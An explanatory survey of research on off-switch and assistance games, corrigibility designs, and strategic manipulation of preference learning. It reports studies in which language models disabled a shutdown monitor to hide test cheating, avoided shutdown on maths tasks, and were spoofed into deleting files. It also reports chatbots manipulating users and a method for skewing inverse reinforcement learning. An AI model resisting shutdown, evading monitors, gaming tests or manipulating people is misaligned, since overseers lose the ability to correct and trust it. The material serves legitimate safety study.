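| Human sees | Robot sees 1 | Robot sees 2 | Robot sees 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Row 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| Row 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| Row 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Without messages, the robot does best always to ask. The human approves only in row 4, and the average payoff is 5.

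Suppose the robot has a lamp that can show red or green. It does best to use the two colours to tell her whether column 1 or column 2 applies, because confusing them loses 20. That leaves no colour for column 3. If the robot used red for both column 1 and column 3, she would approve in row 1 without knowing whether she was gaining 10 or losing 2. The robot does slightly better to act without asking in column 3, where its mistakes are small. The average payoff rises to 6.58, and the robot now asks only two times in three. With a third colour, it would go back to always asking, and the average payoff would be 6.92.

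With the payoffs that Garber and colleagues printed, a robot with two messages does equally well in column 3 whether it always asks or acts alone, so their example does not quite prove the claim. Raising one payoff by half, from 2 to 3 on the scale used here, breaks the tie. Their stronger conclusion then holds too. Making column 3 more common and adjusting the payoffs to match can produce a case where a single extra message takes the robot from always asking to almost never asking.

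Letting the human send messages can also have an unexpected effect, making the robot ask more often. In one of the paper's examples, the robot asks 20% of the time when she can't send any message and 40% of the time when she can first send it one of two.

### Questions that work as warnings

All these plans assume that the human understands what it means when the robot asks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies what happens if the human treats the robot's question as a formality.

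In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a top shelf at high speed. This is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if its bracket is broken. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is broken, but the operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she values the outcomes this way, and that otherwise she wouldn't mind the accident enough to want the robot to stop. Asking her lowers the payoff by 100.

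If she learns nothing from being asked, she values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and approves it. The robot foresees this and knows that asking would lower the payoff, so it grabs without asking and brings down the stack. If they both understand that the robot asks only when something is wrong, she stops it as soon as it asks. Averaged over all cases, this understanding is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

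The accident depends partly on Tong not letting the robot drop its own proposal. It can only go ahead or ask. In the original off-switch game, the robot could also switch itself off. With that option, Tong's robot would prefer switching off to going ahead unless the grab was worth more than 840 to the other kind of operator. The example is still a good argument against asking about everything, because a robot that asks before every grab gives the operator no reason to look up when the bracket is broken.

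Repetition helps in this model, whereas it weakened deference in the hundred-round game. This is because a shutdown in Tong's game cancels only the current proposal, so the robot can obey without losing later rounds. The operator can also learn from accidents. With a broken bracket, each grab has a 90% chance of dropping something, and she knows what is wrong after one drop.

The robot can teach her less destructively by asking even though it expects her to approve this time. Tong assumes that she acts on the warning only from the next round. The robot then loses 100 and still has the first accident, but she will stop it from then on. For a robot that values each round 90% as much as the one before, asking is better than always going ahead if it thinks there is more than about a 13% chance that she minds the accident. Tong does not work out the best policy over many rounds, and Benavoli and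 colleagues leave the repeated version of their signalling game to future work.

### AI systems that know more than their overseers

Tong compares the warehouse operator to a chief executive who supervises an AI coding agent. The agent has read the whole codebase and found that a change it is about to make will cause login failures. The executive could not have found this out, but knows better than the agent how much unreliable logins would hurt the company. Each knows something the other doesn't, so we can't determine from theory alone whether the agent should always ask.

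Designers therefore can't assume that an AI system will defer more if they give its overseer a better dashboard or a short summary of its reasoning. A full account of everything relevant would be enough, but the overseer may not have time to read it or may not understand it. Anything less could increase or decrease deference, so designers would have to check the effect for each system.

They could instead require the system to ask every time and accept the loss, which was 0.75 out of 1.75 in the first file example and 1/6 out of 4/3 in the second. These figures assume that the payoffs are right. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about, so a plan that maximises it by avoiding shutdown may not be what she wants.

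Private information also makes such a mistake harder to detect. When Robbie runs legacy code without asking, Harriet can't see that the code is legacy. If Robbie had a sign error in its payoffs, it might also run modern code on version 1.0 without asking, and she would find out only when her computer crashed.

A real overseer may also fail to work out what the system's choice to ask implies. Finding the best joint plan is computationally hard in general (the corresponding yes-or-no problem is NP-complete), and people who can't coordinate beforehand tend to reason only a step or two ahead. Garber and his co-authors therefore also consider a human who decides on her own evidence alone and infers nothing from the robot's choice to ask. The surprising results about the file and bug examples still hold for her. She can also be worse off with more information. In one example, it lowers the average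 payoff from 1/2 to 1/3 because she starts to refuse an action that the robot would have proposed only when it was safe.

A robot trying to help this human would have a reason to keep her less informed. It cannot do so in the one-round game, where chance decides what each player sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) covers a more general setting, in which private information can arrive many times and each player's actions can affect what the other observes. Garber and his co-authors cite work on such games in which an assistant that is trying to help the human still has an incentive to tamper with what she sees.

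## Robots that serve several people

In almost every game so far, the human and the robot have wanted the same outcome, even when they knew different things. This changes if Robbie also serves Harriet's flatmate, Sam. Robbie can try to do what is best for Harriet and Sam together, but Harriet wants what is best for herself and may do better by misleading Robbie.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended assistance games to several principals, the people on whose behalf a robot acts. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) developed the work further in a December paper with the same main title. Both papers study how a robot can learn what several people want, but neither analyses an off switch. Their work matters for shutdown because a robot has reason to defer only if people's answers are good evidence about its goal.

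### Why the game is no longer fully cooperative

A robot that serves several people needs a rule for combining their rewards. Fickinger and colleagues mostly use the sum, though they also mention maximising the reward of whoever fares worst. Each person still receives only her own reward, so she gains by shifting the robot's behaviour towards her own wishes, even if the others lose more than she gains.

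The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that this problem is hard to avoid. A procedure for making a joint decision is *straightforward* if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. If people may have any preferences and chance plays no part, a procedure is straightforward only if one person decides or there are only two possible outcomes. In 1978 Gibbard extended the theorem to procedures that involve chance. A straightforward procedure must then be a lottery over simpler ones, each of which either has only two possible outcomes or lets only one person affect the result. Rolling a die to decide whose favourite wins is an example.

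The theorem applies to robots that learn by watching each person demonstrate a task. The robot's learning method turns these demonstrations into behaviour, much as an election turns ballots into a winner. Unless the method is one of Gibbard's exceptions, somebody will sometimes do better by adapting her demonstration to what the others show. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, or whether people would notice the opportunity.

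### How to exaggerate

Fickinger and colleagues show how to manipulate maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the popular method that Milli and colleagues discussed. The robot pools everyone's demonstrations and finds the single reward function that explains them best. At the best fit, the average features of the robot's behaviour match the average features of the demonstrations. One of N people who knows what the others will show can therefore work out how to bring the average to her own ideal:

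her demonstration = N × her ideal − the sum of the others' demonstrations

Suppose Harriet wants Robbie to spend six hours a week cleaning the kitchen, and Sam wants two. If each demonstrates by cleaning for that long, Robbie settles on the average, four. But if Harriet knows that Sam will clean for two hours, she can clean for 2 × 6 − 2 = 10 hours and get the six she wants. Sam can respond by not cleaning at all. If ten hours is the most anyone can manage, Robbie ends up cleaning for five and has learned only that Harriet wants more cleaning than Sam does.

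The researchers tested this in a 5-by-6 grid with three features, using 40-step demonstrations. The strategic person gave the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. When the other person cared only about the first feature, demonstrating honestly worked best for her, since their interests were close. When the other person cared only about the third, she did better by demonstrating a path she would not have chosen for its own sake, and the robot's behaviour shifted towards her wishes.

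A computer found these paths quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect the robot. The December paper presents the method as an exact way to compute the best demonstration. The July paper calls it a heuristic, which seems right, because the program searches for the closest achievable average and not directly for the highest reward. The experiment assumes that one person is always honest and that the other knows exactly what that person will show.

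Crude exaggeration requires much less knowledge. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned to converse from messages people sent it on Twitter. In less than a day, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this partly to how extreme the pranksters' messages were and partly to how many they sent. The pranksters also knew they were training a system, and they wanted entertainment, whereas Microsoft wanted a bot that talked like an ordinary person.

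### Making lies expensive

Cleaning a kitchen for ten hours is tiring, which may deter Harriet from exaggerating. Fickinger and colleagues build their remedy on this. They suppose that each person maximises

*c* × (reward from her own demonstration) + (reward from the robot's behaviour)

where *c* is the weight she puts on the demonstration itself. If *c* is zero, a demonstration is only a message, and Gibbard's theorem applies in full. If *c* is large, a misleading demonstration costs her more than she could gain from it.

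For a single choice with whole-number rewards from 0 to *B*, the threshold is *B*. A demonstration that is not one of her best lowers her payoff by at least *c*, and the resulting change in the robot's behaviour raises it by at most *B*, so she will always give one of her best demonstrations if *c* is greater than *B*. If rewards need not be whole numbers, the threshold is *B*/δ, where δ is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best. This threshold can be very high when someone likes their top two options almost equally.

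The December paper defines *B* as the largest reward for a single step but applies the same threshold to tasks with many steps. That threshold is too low for these tasks, because Harriet might lose only *c* in total from a lie and gain up to *B* at every step. It must be multiplied by the number of steps. In the grid experiment, the strategic person became honest when *c* passed 100, and the two people's combined reward from the robot's behaviour rose significantly.

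A smaller *c* still helps. Suppose Harriet, Sam and a third flatmate, Ana, vote on where Robbie should book dinner. The restaurant with the most votes wins, and Robbie breaks ties at random. The three restaurants are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to Harriet. If Sam votes for one of the two she likes less and Ana votes for the other, an honest vote from Harriet produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. She therefore lies and votes for her second choice, which wins and is worth 0.4 to her.

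Now suppose each of them votes by eating lunch at a restaurant, and lunch matters as much as dinner (*c* = 1). Harriet votes honestly, because honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to her and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, across all the ways to divide a total value of 1 among three options, the share of preferences that can give a voter reason to lie falls from 1/3 to 1/9. The same calculation gives 1/(6*c* + 3) for any *c*, or about 1.6% when *c* is 10. The July paper instead says that demonstrating removes the incentive to lie for 1/9 of preferences, but that share should be 2/9.

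People also lose more by lying when they have to do it repeatedly. In the July paper, the robot can let people choose among the options many times before it makes one choice of its own. Suppose Robbie counts the restaurant where Harriet eats lunch most often as her vote for dinner. To cast a false vote, she must eat in the wrong place at least half the time, and she loses at least 0.1 on each such lunch. She can gain at most 0.5 from dinner, so with more than ten lunches, she loses more from a false vote than she can gain.

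This guarantee assumes that Robbie books only one dinner. If it were going to book a hundred dinners, Harriet would have to eat more than a thousand lunches first. People usually want a robot to do far more work than they demonstrate, which makes *c* small, so the remedy is weakest where a robot would be most useful.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have stayed polite if it had learned from people's work accounts, where abusive messages have consequences. That is plausible, but the honesty results rely on a different kind of incentive. They require the demonstration to reward people for the same things they want from the robot, as lunch does in the restaurant example. An employer's disapproval deters sincere but unpopular opinions as well as pranks.

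### A compromise that nobody demonstrates

Even honest demonstrations can fail to show what is best for a group. Suppose Robbie is choosing a holiday for Harriet and Sam, who value the options as follows.

| Destination | Harriet | Sam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hills | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Coast | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| City | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If Harriet and Sam always pick their favourites, Harriet picks the hills and Sam picks the city. Robbie never learns that the coast is a good compromise, because they would make the same choices if neither liked the coast at all. It therefore books the hills or the city and loses 0.2 every time. The July paper proves that a robot that watches first and then acts loses nothing when it serves one perfectly rational person, but when it serves several, its losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds for some preferences.

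Fickinger and colleagues propose a collaborative procedure for learning people's second choices. The robot asks each person in turn to choose an option, and grants it only if she has not chosen it before. People prefer to have good things sooner, so they choose their favourite first, then their second favourite, and so on. An option earns one point each time it is someone's first choice, half a point for a second choice, and a third of a point for a third. The robot has a 50% chance overall of stopping the procedure and picking an option at random. Otherwise it picks an option with a probability proportional to its points.

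The procedure is a kind of lottery that Gibbard's 1978 theorem permits. Each person's ranking of the options shifts the odds by the same amount whatever the others do, so she can't gain by misstating it. The researchers prove that the best possible total reward is at most O(√(*M* log *M*)) times what the procedure achieves on average, where *M* is the number of options. For 100 options, √(*M* log *M*) is about 21, and the actual bound is some constant multiple of that. Choosing among the 100 options at random could do 100 times worse than the best one.

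This is a worst-case guarantee, and it allows large losses. In the holiday example, the coast earns 1 point and the other two earn 4/3 each. Robbie would draw the coast only 27% of the time, for an average total of 0.65, slightly less than the 0.67 it would get by choosing at random. Under this procedure, Robbie learns how people rank the options but not how strongly they feel about them.

### Strategic labellers

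Companies face a version of this problem when they train language models on people's choices between two answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that two recent methods for combining diverse preferences give people an incentive to steer the result by choosing dishonestly. With one of these methods, a single dishonest person can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

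They also use Gibbard's theorem to prove that a method that always makes honesty the best policy for each of *k* people can achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible total in the worst case. A method that follows one person may ignore everyone else, and a method that considers only two outcomes may miss all the good ones.

Their remedy is to estimate each person's preferences separately and take the median for each feature. If Harriet wants six hours of cleaning, Sam two and Ana five, the median is five, and Harriet can't raise it by demonstrating ten. Since the estimates are uncertain, the method then picks the behaviour with the best worst-case result. The remaining gain from lying shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons. The result depends on a strong assumption, roughly that the system can adjust each feature independently. The median also doesn't reflect how much the people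 on either side of it stand to lose.

### One switch and two people

The following example does not come from any of these papers. Robbie is considering a plan to rearrange the flat. The plan is equally likely to be worth 3 to Harriet and −1 to Sam, or −3 to Harriet and 1 to Sam. Harriet and Sam know which, but Robbie doesn't. Robbie maximises the sum of the two values, which is either 2 or −2, so acting directly is worth 0 on average, the same as switching off.

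| Who holds the switch | Total is 2 | Total is −2 | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harriet | Plan goes ahead | Harriet stops it | +1 |
| Sam | Sam stops it | Plan goes ahead | −1 |

Robbie gains by deferring to Harriet but loses by deferring to Sam, even though Sam makes no mistakes, Robbie's beliefs are correct and asking carries no penalty. With one human, these conditions guaranteed that deferring could do no harm. The guarantee fails here only because Sam's interests differ from the total that Robbie maximises.

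Sam's answer is still useful to Robbie, since a refusal from him means that the plan is good overall. If Robbie could hear the answer and then decide for itself, it would do the opposite of what Sam asked. But if Sam realised this, he would have a reason to give the opposite answer, so Robbie could learn nothing from him.

More generally, suppose the person with the switch judges her own interests perfectly. The robot loses nothing by deferring to her only if, on average, the actions she would stop are no better for the group than switching off and the actions she would approve are no worse. The off-switch theorem covers the special case in which she is the only member of the group.

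The answer also depends on how the robot compares one person's gains with another's. If Robbie treated Harriet's and Sam's stakes as equal, the total would be zero in both cases, so it would make no difference who held the switch. If Robbie maximised the utility of whoever fared worst, it would switch itself off without asking either of them, because the plan always harms somebody.

### A veto for each person, or a majority?

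Harriet and Sam could share the switch. If each has a veto, one of them always uses it and the plan never goes ahead. A majority vote always ends in a tie, and Δ is zero however they break it. The rules differ more when there are three people. The table below gives Δ for the original example and two others. In the middle column, Ana has the same interests as Sam, so the total is 1 or −1. In the last column, the three people's interests are unrelated, and the plan's value to each follows a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

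| Who can stop Robbie | Harriet and Sam | Ana sides with Sam | Unrelated interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harriet alone | +1 | +0.5 | −0.11 |
| Sam alone | −1 | −0.5 | −0.11 |
| Any one person | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| A majority | 0 | −0.5 | +0.11 |

If each person has a veto, no plan that leaves someone worse off can go ahead. But this can give the robot the strongest reason to disable the switch. When people's interests are unrelated, Robbie expects the plan to be worth 1.5 in total, yet someone objects about two-thirds of the time. With ten such people, someone would object 97.5% of the time.

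A majority vote works better there because the total is negative on average when two of the three object. It fails in the middle column, where Sam and Ana outvote Harriet even though she has more at stake than the two of them combined.

Unlike the other decisions in this section, a vote on whether to stop has only two outcomes, so Gibbard's theorem allows a procedure in which nobody gains by lying. Under majority rule or a veto, everyone does best to vote honestly, as long as the robot abides by the result and does not use the votes to choose its later proposals. These votes show only who is for stopping and who is against it. If Robbie instead asked how much the plan was worth to each person and added up the answers, Sam could exaggerate and report a loss of 100. Economists sometimes solve this problem by charging people for their influence on the result, but Fickinger and colleagues leave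 payments out of their setting.

### Who may stop a real system

An AI agent's developer, the organisation that deploys it, its operator and its users may all have claims on its behaviour. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* treats whose claim should prevail as partly a question of governance that technical work can't settle. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but does not specify who may order a halt.

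Perez's simplest example is an escalator, which anyone may stop. A switch that everyone may use can still go unused when it matters. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and people walked past him for more than twenty minutes before an employee pressed the stop button. He later died. Pressing the button needlessly can also injure the people riding.

The game with one human also assumes that the robot knows who is speaking. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. He argues that something outside the agent should check who is giving a stop command and whether that person is authorized to give it.

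Even when the order of authority is clear, current models don't always follow it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 language models on instructions from several users. In one example, a chief executive gives an order to stop developing a new model and an engineer asks to continue. The AI system should follow the executive. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when users agreed and 86.8% when their instructions conflicted. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 86% and 62%.

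These tests measure whether a model applies a given ranking of people. The orders concern projects, not shutting down the model. Yang and colleagues stress that their ranking is part of the test, not a recommendation. Because ranking people by seniority could entrench existing power, the researchers want authority to come from explicit rules that users can contest.

### Several robots

People with conflicting interests may also each have their own robot. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether robots that would defer when alone still defer when they act at the same time. They show that for a single robot with bell-shaped beliefs and a noisily rational human, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when |μ| is no more than σ²/(2β). Two robots that each meet this condition also defer as a pair if the value of their actions together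 is the sum of the separate values. If the actions interact, the pair may not defer even though each robot would defer alone.

In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) gave two robots the option of asking one human who is only sometimes rational. When the robots were unsure whether their interests conflicted, their interaction in some cases led a robot to ask more often as the human became less rational.

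An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues gives an example in which two nations each rely on their own AI system to respond to a threat to undersea cables. In each cell, the first number is system 1's payoff and the second is system 2's.

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits for approval | System 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **System 1 waits for approval** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
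| **System 1 switches off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the other system is off, each does best to wait for its human's approval. If both are running, there are two stable outcomes: both wait and receive 6 each, or both act without approval and receive 3 each. The second is stable because a system that waits while the other acts receives only 2. With these payoffs, a system should act without approval only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

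## When a robot that learns values will shut down on request

Most of the games so far show how a robot can come to ignore or avoid its off switch. Carey and Everitt instead set out conditions under which a robot shuts down when it should. They need several definitions of correct shutdown, because a robot can meet one and fail another.

### Four chatbots

The running example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking. Some users value the conversation, and others would be better off without it. The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate the user. The user then tells it to stop or carry on, and it decides how to respond. If told to stop, it could, for instance, open a new chat window.

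- The chatbot is *obedient* if it shuts down whenever the user asks, along with any subagents it has created.
- The user is *vigilant* if she asks for a shutdown whenever, going by what she knows, she would otherwise be worse off. She may also ask when she doesn't need to. A chatbot that lies to her or withholds information can destroy her vigilance, so this is the paper's test of whether it keeps her informed.
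- The chatbot is *cautious* if shutting it down does no harm on average. Otherwise it could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant user would never ask it to stop.
- It is *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever the user would be better off, going by what she knows, whether or not she asks.

Suppose the conversation is worth 1 to half the users and −1 to the rest, and shutting down is worth 0. Manipulation makes each user ask for the opposite of what she wants.

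| Chatbot | Obedient | User vigilant | Shutdown aligned | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects the user and obeys | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| Respects the user and never stops | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| Manipulates the user and obeys | Yes | No | No | −0.5 |
| Manipulates the user and does the opposite of what she asks | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |

The user in the bottom row counts as vigilant only because she never needs to ask the chatbot to stop. It already stops whenever she would want it to.

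Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and keeps the human vigilant. They prove that such an agent never leaves the human worse off on average. Caution guarantees that stopping is harmless. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, so it is harmless too.

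A cautious, shutdown-aligned agent passes the same test, so by this measure the chatbots in the top and bottom rows are equally good. They differ if users come to care only about whether the chatbot does what they say. The respectful chatbot still serves them, but the one that does the opposite is now worth −1. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent stays at least as good as shutdown under every change in the human's values that leaves her vigilance intact if and only if the agent is obedient and keeps her vigilant. An agent that only works out when to stop lacks this guarantee if it is wrong about her.

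Shutdown instructability has its own drawbacks, since it requires constant supervision and still permits some manipulation. In one of the paper's examples, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let the agent continue, because the cure outweighs the manipulation.

### Four conditions for an assistance game

A robot in an assistance game aims to be shutdown aligned, since it tries to do what is best for the human. Carey and Everitt prove that it succeeds under four conditions:

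1. **It knows what she wants.** When it decides whether to shut down, its observations have revealed the hidden variable that represents her preferences. Robbie knows for certain whether Harriet likes the hotel.
2. **It controls its own shutdown.** If it decides to shut down, it really does. This can fail if the robot has handed its work to other systems that carry on without it.
3. **She never asks for an unneeded shutdown.** If carrying on would be better for her, she doesn't tell it to stop.
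4. **It knows what she observed.** Apart from her preferences, the robot can see everything that her request depends on.

The condition on unneeded requests doesn't seem necessary for shutdown alignment. A robot that knows what the human wants and what she has seen, and can switch itself off, will do so whenever that is better for her. The condition ensures it also obeys her, because she never makes a request it would have reason to refuse.

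The table matches failures from earlier sections to the conditions.

| Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Robbie confidently books a hotel that Harriet may dislike | It doesn't know what she wants |
| Robbie misreads Harriet's mixed-up seat letters | It doesn't know what she wants, but is nearly certain that it does |
| A fully updated robot has settled on the wrong values | It doesn't know what people want |
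| A toddler presses the car's switch for no reason | The child asks for an unneeded shutdown |
| In the hundred-round game, the human can reject *a* only by ordering a shutdown | She asks for an unneeded shutdown |
| Sam stops a plan that is good for the group | By the group's standard, he asks for an unneeded shutdown |
| Robbie runs legacy code without knowing Harriet's version | It doesn't know what she observed |
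| The warehouse robot cannot drop its own proposal | It doesn't control its own shutdown |
| A sign error makes Robbie serve the peanut stew | None of the four conditions has to fail |

The sign error gets past all four because the proposition takes for granted that the robot maximises the human's true utility.

The off-switch theorem relies on the robot not knowing what the human wants, while a result about assistance games requires it to know. Both conditions can hold if the robot is unsure before it asks and the answer tells it what the human wants. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask, but it will stop at the right times only if it can learn enough from the answer.

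A second theorem shows that a robot's remaining uncertainty can guarantee a weaker form of obedience. It applies to a cautious, shutdown-aligned robot that controls its own shutdown and sometimes stays on. Suppose that whenever the human asks for a shutdown or fails to be vigilant, the robot can't rule out that stopping would be better. Then it must keep her vigilant and obey the requests she actually makes. Full obedience is stricter because it also covers requests she would not normally make.

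Carey and Everitt also give an example where an assistance-game robot does harm. A person has three possible instructions, and one of them is to shut down. Manipulating her gains a little extra reward but scrambles her answers in one of two ways. The robot manipulates her anyway, because it thinks it knows which way and can unscramble them. If it is right, the result is worth slightly more than 2/3. If it has picked the wrong way, the result is −2/3, when simply asking and obeying would have earned 2/3 in either case. (The appendix describes one of these people as immune to manipulation, but the robot's policy makes sense only if her answers shift too.)

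Carey and Everitt's own proposal is to let an agent pursue any goal, as long as it is obedient and cautious and keeps the human vigilant. But the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility, and anyone who could write that down could simply tell the agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as having AI systems debate a plan in front of the human or favouring actions with small or reversible effects.

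### Paying a robot to wait

Aran Nayebi's design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* rewards deference directly. The robot has five separate utilities, in order of priority:

1. waiting for the human's approval;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing its ordinary task.

The robot maximises a weighted sum of scores, with weights far enough apart that no gain from the task can make up for a loss on safety. For example, waiting scores 1 and acting without approval scores −1, so if the weight on waiting is α₁, waiting adds 2α₁ more to the sum than acting without approval. The design requires this difference to exceed the most the robot could lose on truth, reversibility and the task combined.

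Such a robot waits even if it is certain that the action is good and thinks the human often errs. The optimistic Robbie bypassed Harriet to avoid an expected loss of 0.32, but with Nayebi's weights that loss would be far too small to change its decision. The result also holds in the partially observable game, whatever the robot and the human each know. The drawback is that a robot that always waits for approval has the same problem as the household robot that asked before it picked up a mug.

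The design replaces uncertainty about preferences with the assumption that engineers can accurately measure qualities such as deference and honesty. To show that the human also benefits, Nayebi borrows the assumptions that the human is vigilant and that shutdown is harmless. Small measurement errors are tolerable in a single round because the bound on the chance of failure grows only in proportion to them.

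The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker than it looks. Its proof requires the safety margins in one round to outweigh anything the robot might gain in all later rounds. With the paper's ranking of the weights, this is possible only if the robot values a reward one round later less than a ninth as much as the same reward now, so the theorem does not cover a robot that plans ahead. Even for a robot that discounts the future this steeply, the bound on the chance of failure grows more than ninefold with each extra round and is almost uninformative after a few rounds.

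### Rewarding a robot as if it could refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to turn almost any goal into one that makes a robot accept shutdown and other corrections. The robot is given a free way to refuse any correction. For each action, it receives the reward it would expect under the original goal if it took that action and refused all corrections, plus a small bonus if it doesn't actually refuse. The robot cares only about this immediate reward, so it has no future plans to protect.

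In Carey's example, the faulty robot Robbie values serving the stew at 28, and Harriet can press the button only in the hall. Suppose that taking the back door lowers Robbie's reward by 0.01 and that the bonus is 0.1.

| Robbie's plan | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Use the hall and ignore the button | 28 | 28 |
| Use the hall and obey the button | At least 27.93 | 28.10 |
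| Use the back door, but obey if asked | 27.99 | 28.09 |

Robbie now uses the hall and obeys, even though its formula is still wrong and it is still certain that the stew is a good idea. By contrast, Hudson points out that the off-switch game needs a robot that is already trying to maximise the human's utility.

If the back door instead raised Robbie's reward by 0.01, the new goal would lead Robbie to use the back door. The goal would still be corrigible by Hudson's definition, because Robbie would be using it for the extra reward and not to avoid the button. Hudson therefore advises designers to make interfering with the correction system reduce the robot's reward at least slightly, though they may not manage this everywhere.

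The method also assumes that engineers can train an agent to care only about its immediate reward, and that the agent can predict what would happen if it refused corrections. An extension covers successor agents, but it requires a list of the actions that would create incorrigible ones. Hudson relies on the agent's original goal to motivate it to keep people informed and make shutdown harmless.

Hudson tested the method in two simple grid worlds. In the first, a robot could disable two shutdown signals, one authorised and one unauthorised. It was supposed to disable only the unauthorised one, and to accept shutdown if it triggered the authorised one on the way to its goal. A robot with the transformed goal usually did this, while robots using four other methods almost never did. In the second, a robot picked fruit and could receive an order that changed its goal. The transformed goal again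 came closest to the intended behaviour, but a large reward for accepting the change worked about as well. Hudson also gave three language models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed the cheating. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. This fell to 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal, though the models tried to cheat about as often. Because the models were following a description of the goal, the result doesn't show that training would give them the goal itself.

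### An assistant in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds, usually with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the house's blueprint, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated human. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, with an experienced player helping in half of the sessions. A model that only imitated these people built too slowly, and models that only maximised reward built far too fast. The best model, which combined imitation with planning, had built 75% of a house on average after ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people.

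AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go. A neural network predicts what the house will look like and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan. The table compares AssistanceZero with two methods modelled on how companies train language models. Each assistant worked with the simulated human.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Human's building actions |
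|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts what the human would do | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

In a separate comparison, a standard reinforcement-learning method built at most 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27%. Sixteen real people rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which doesn't easily fit the game.

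The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. This resembles deference because the assistant treated her correction as evidence about what she wanted. But the assistant could only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, and the person had no off switch, so the experiment did not test shutdown.

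The experiment also avoided most of the problems described in the earlier sections. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was roughly right, and the programmers knew the reward exactly. The results are good evidence that engineers can build assistance-game agents for complicated tasks, but they don't show how such an agent would behave if its prior were wrong or a person tried to stop it.

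### How today's language models differ

A language model has no explicit list of possible human preferences with a probability for each, and its makers don't train it to maximise one person's utility. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that training on ratings of single answers does little to encourage a model to stay uncertain about what the user wants, or to ask. They sketch a way to train language models in assistance games, with one model simulating the user and another judging whether the task is done, but they have not built it.

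Some of the game's logic might still apply. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that an urgent request to stop is good evidence that continuing would do harm, so an agent that cares about people should become more willing to shut down. This is plausible for a model that cares about the right things and believes the person asking. A model with Carey's sign error, or one that had already attributed the request to a mistake, would not become more willing to shut down.

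The same paper describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Another team found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to shut down. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of the resistance. The off-switch game doesn't include this problem, because its robot always knows what a press means.

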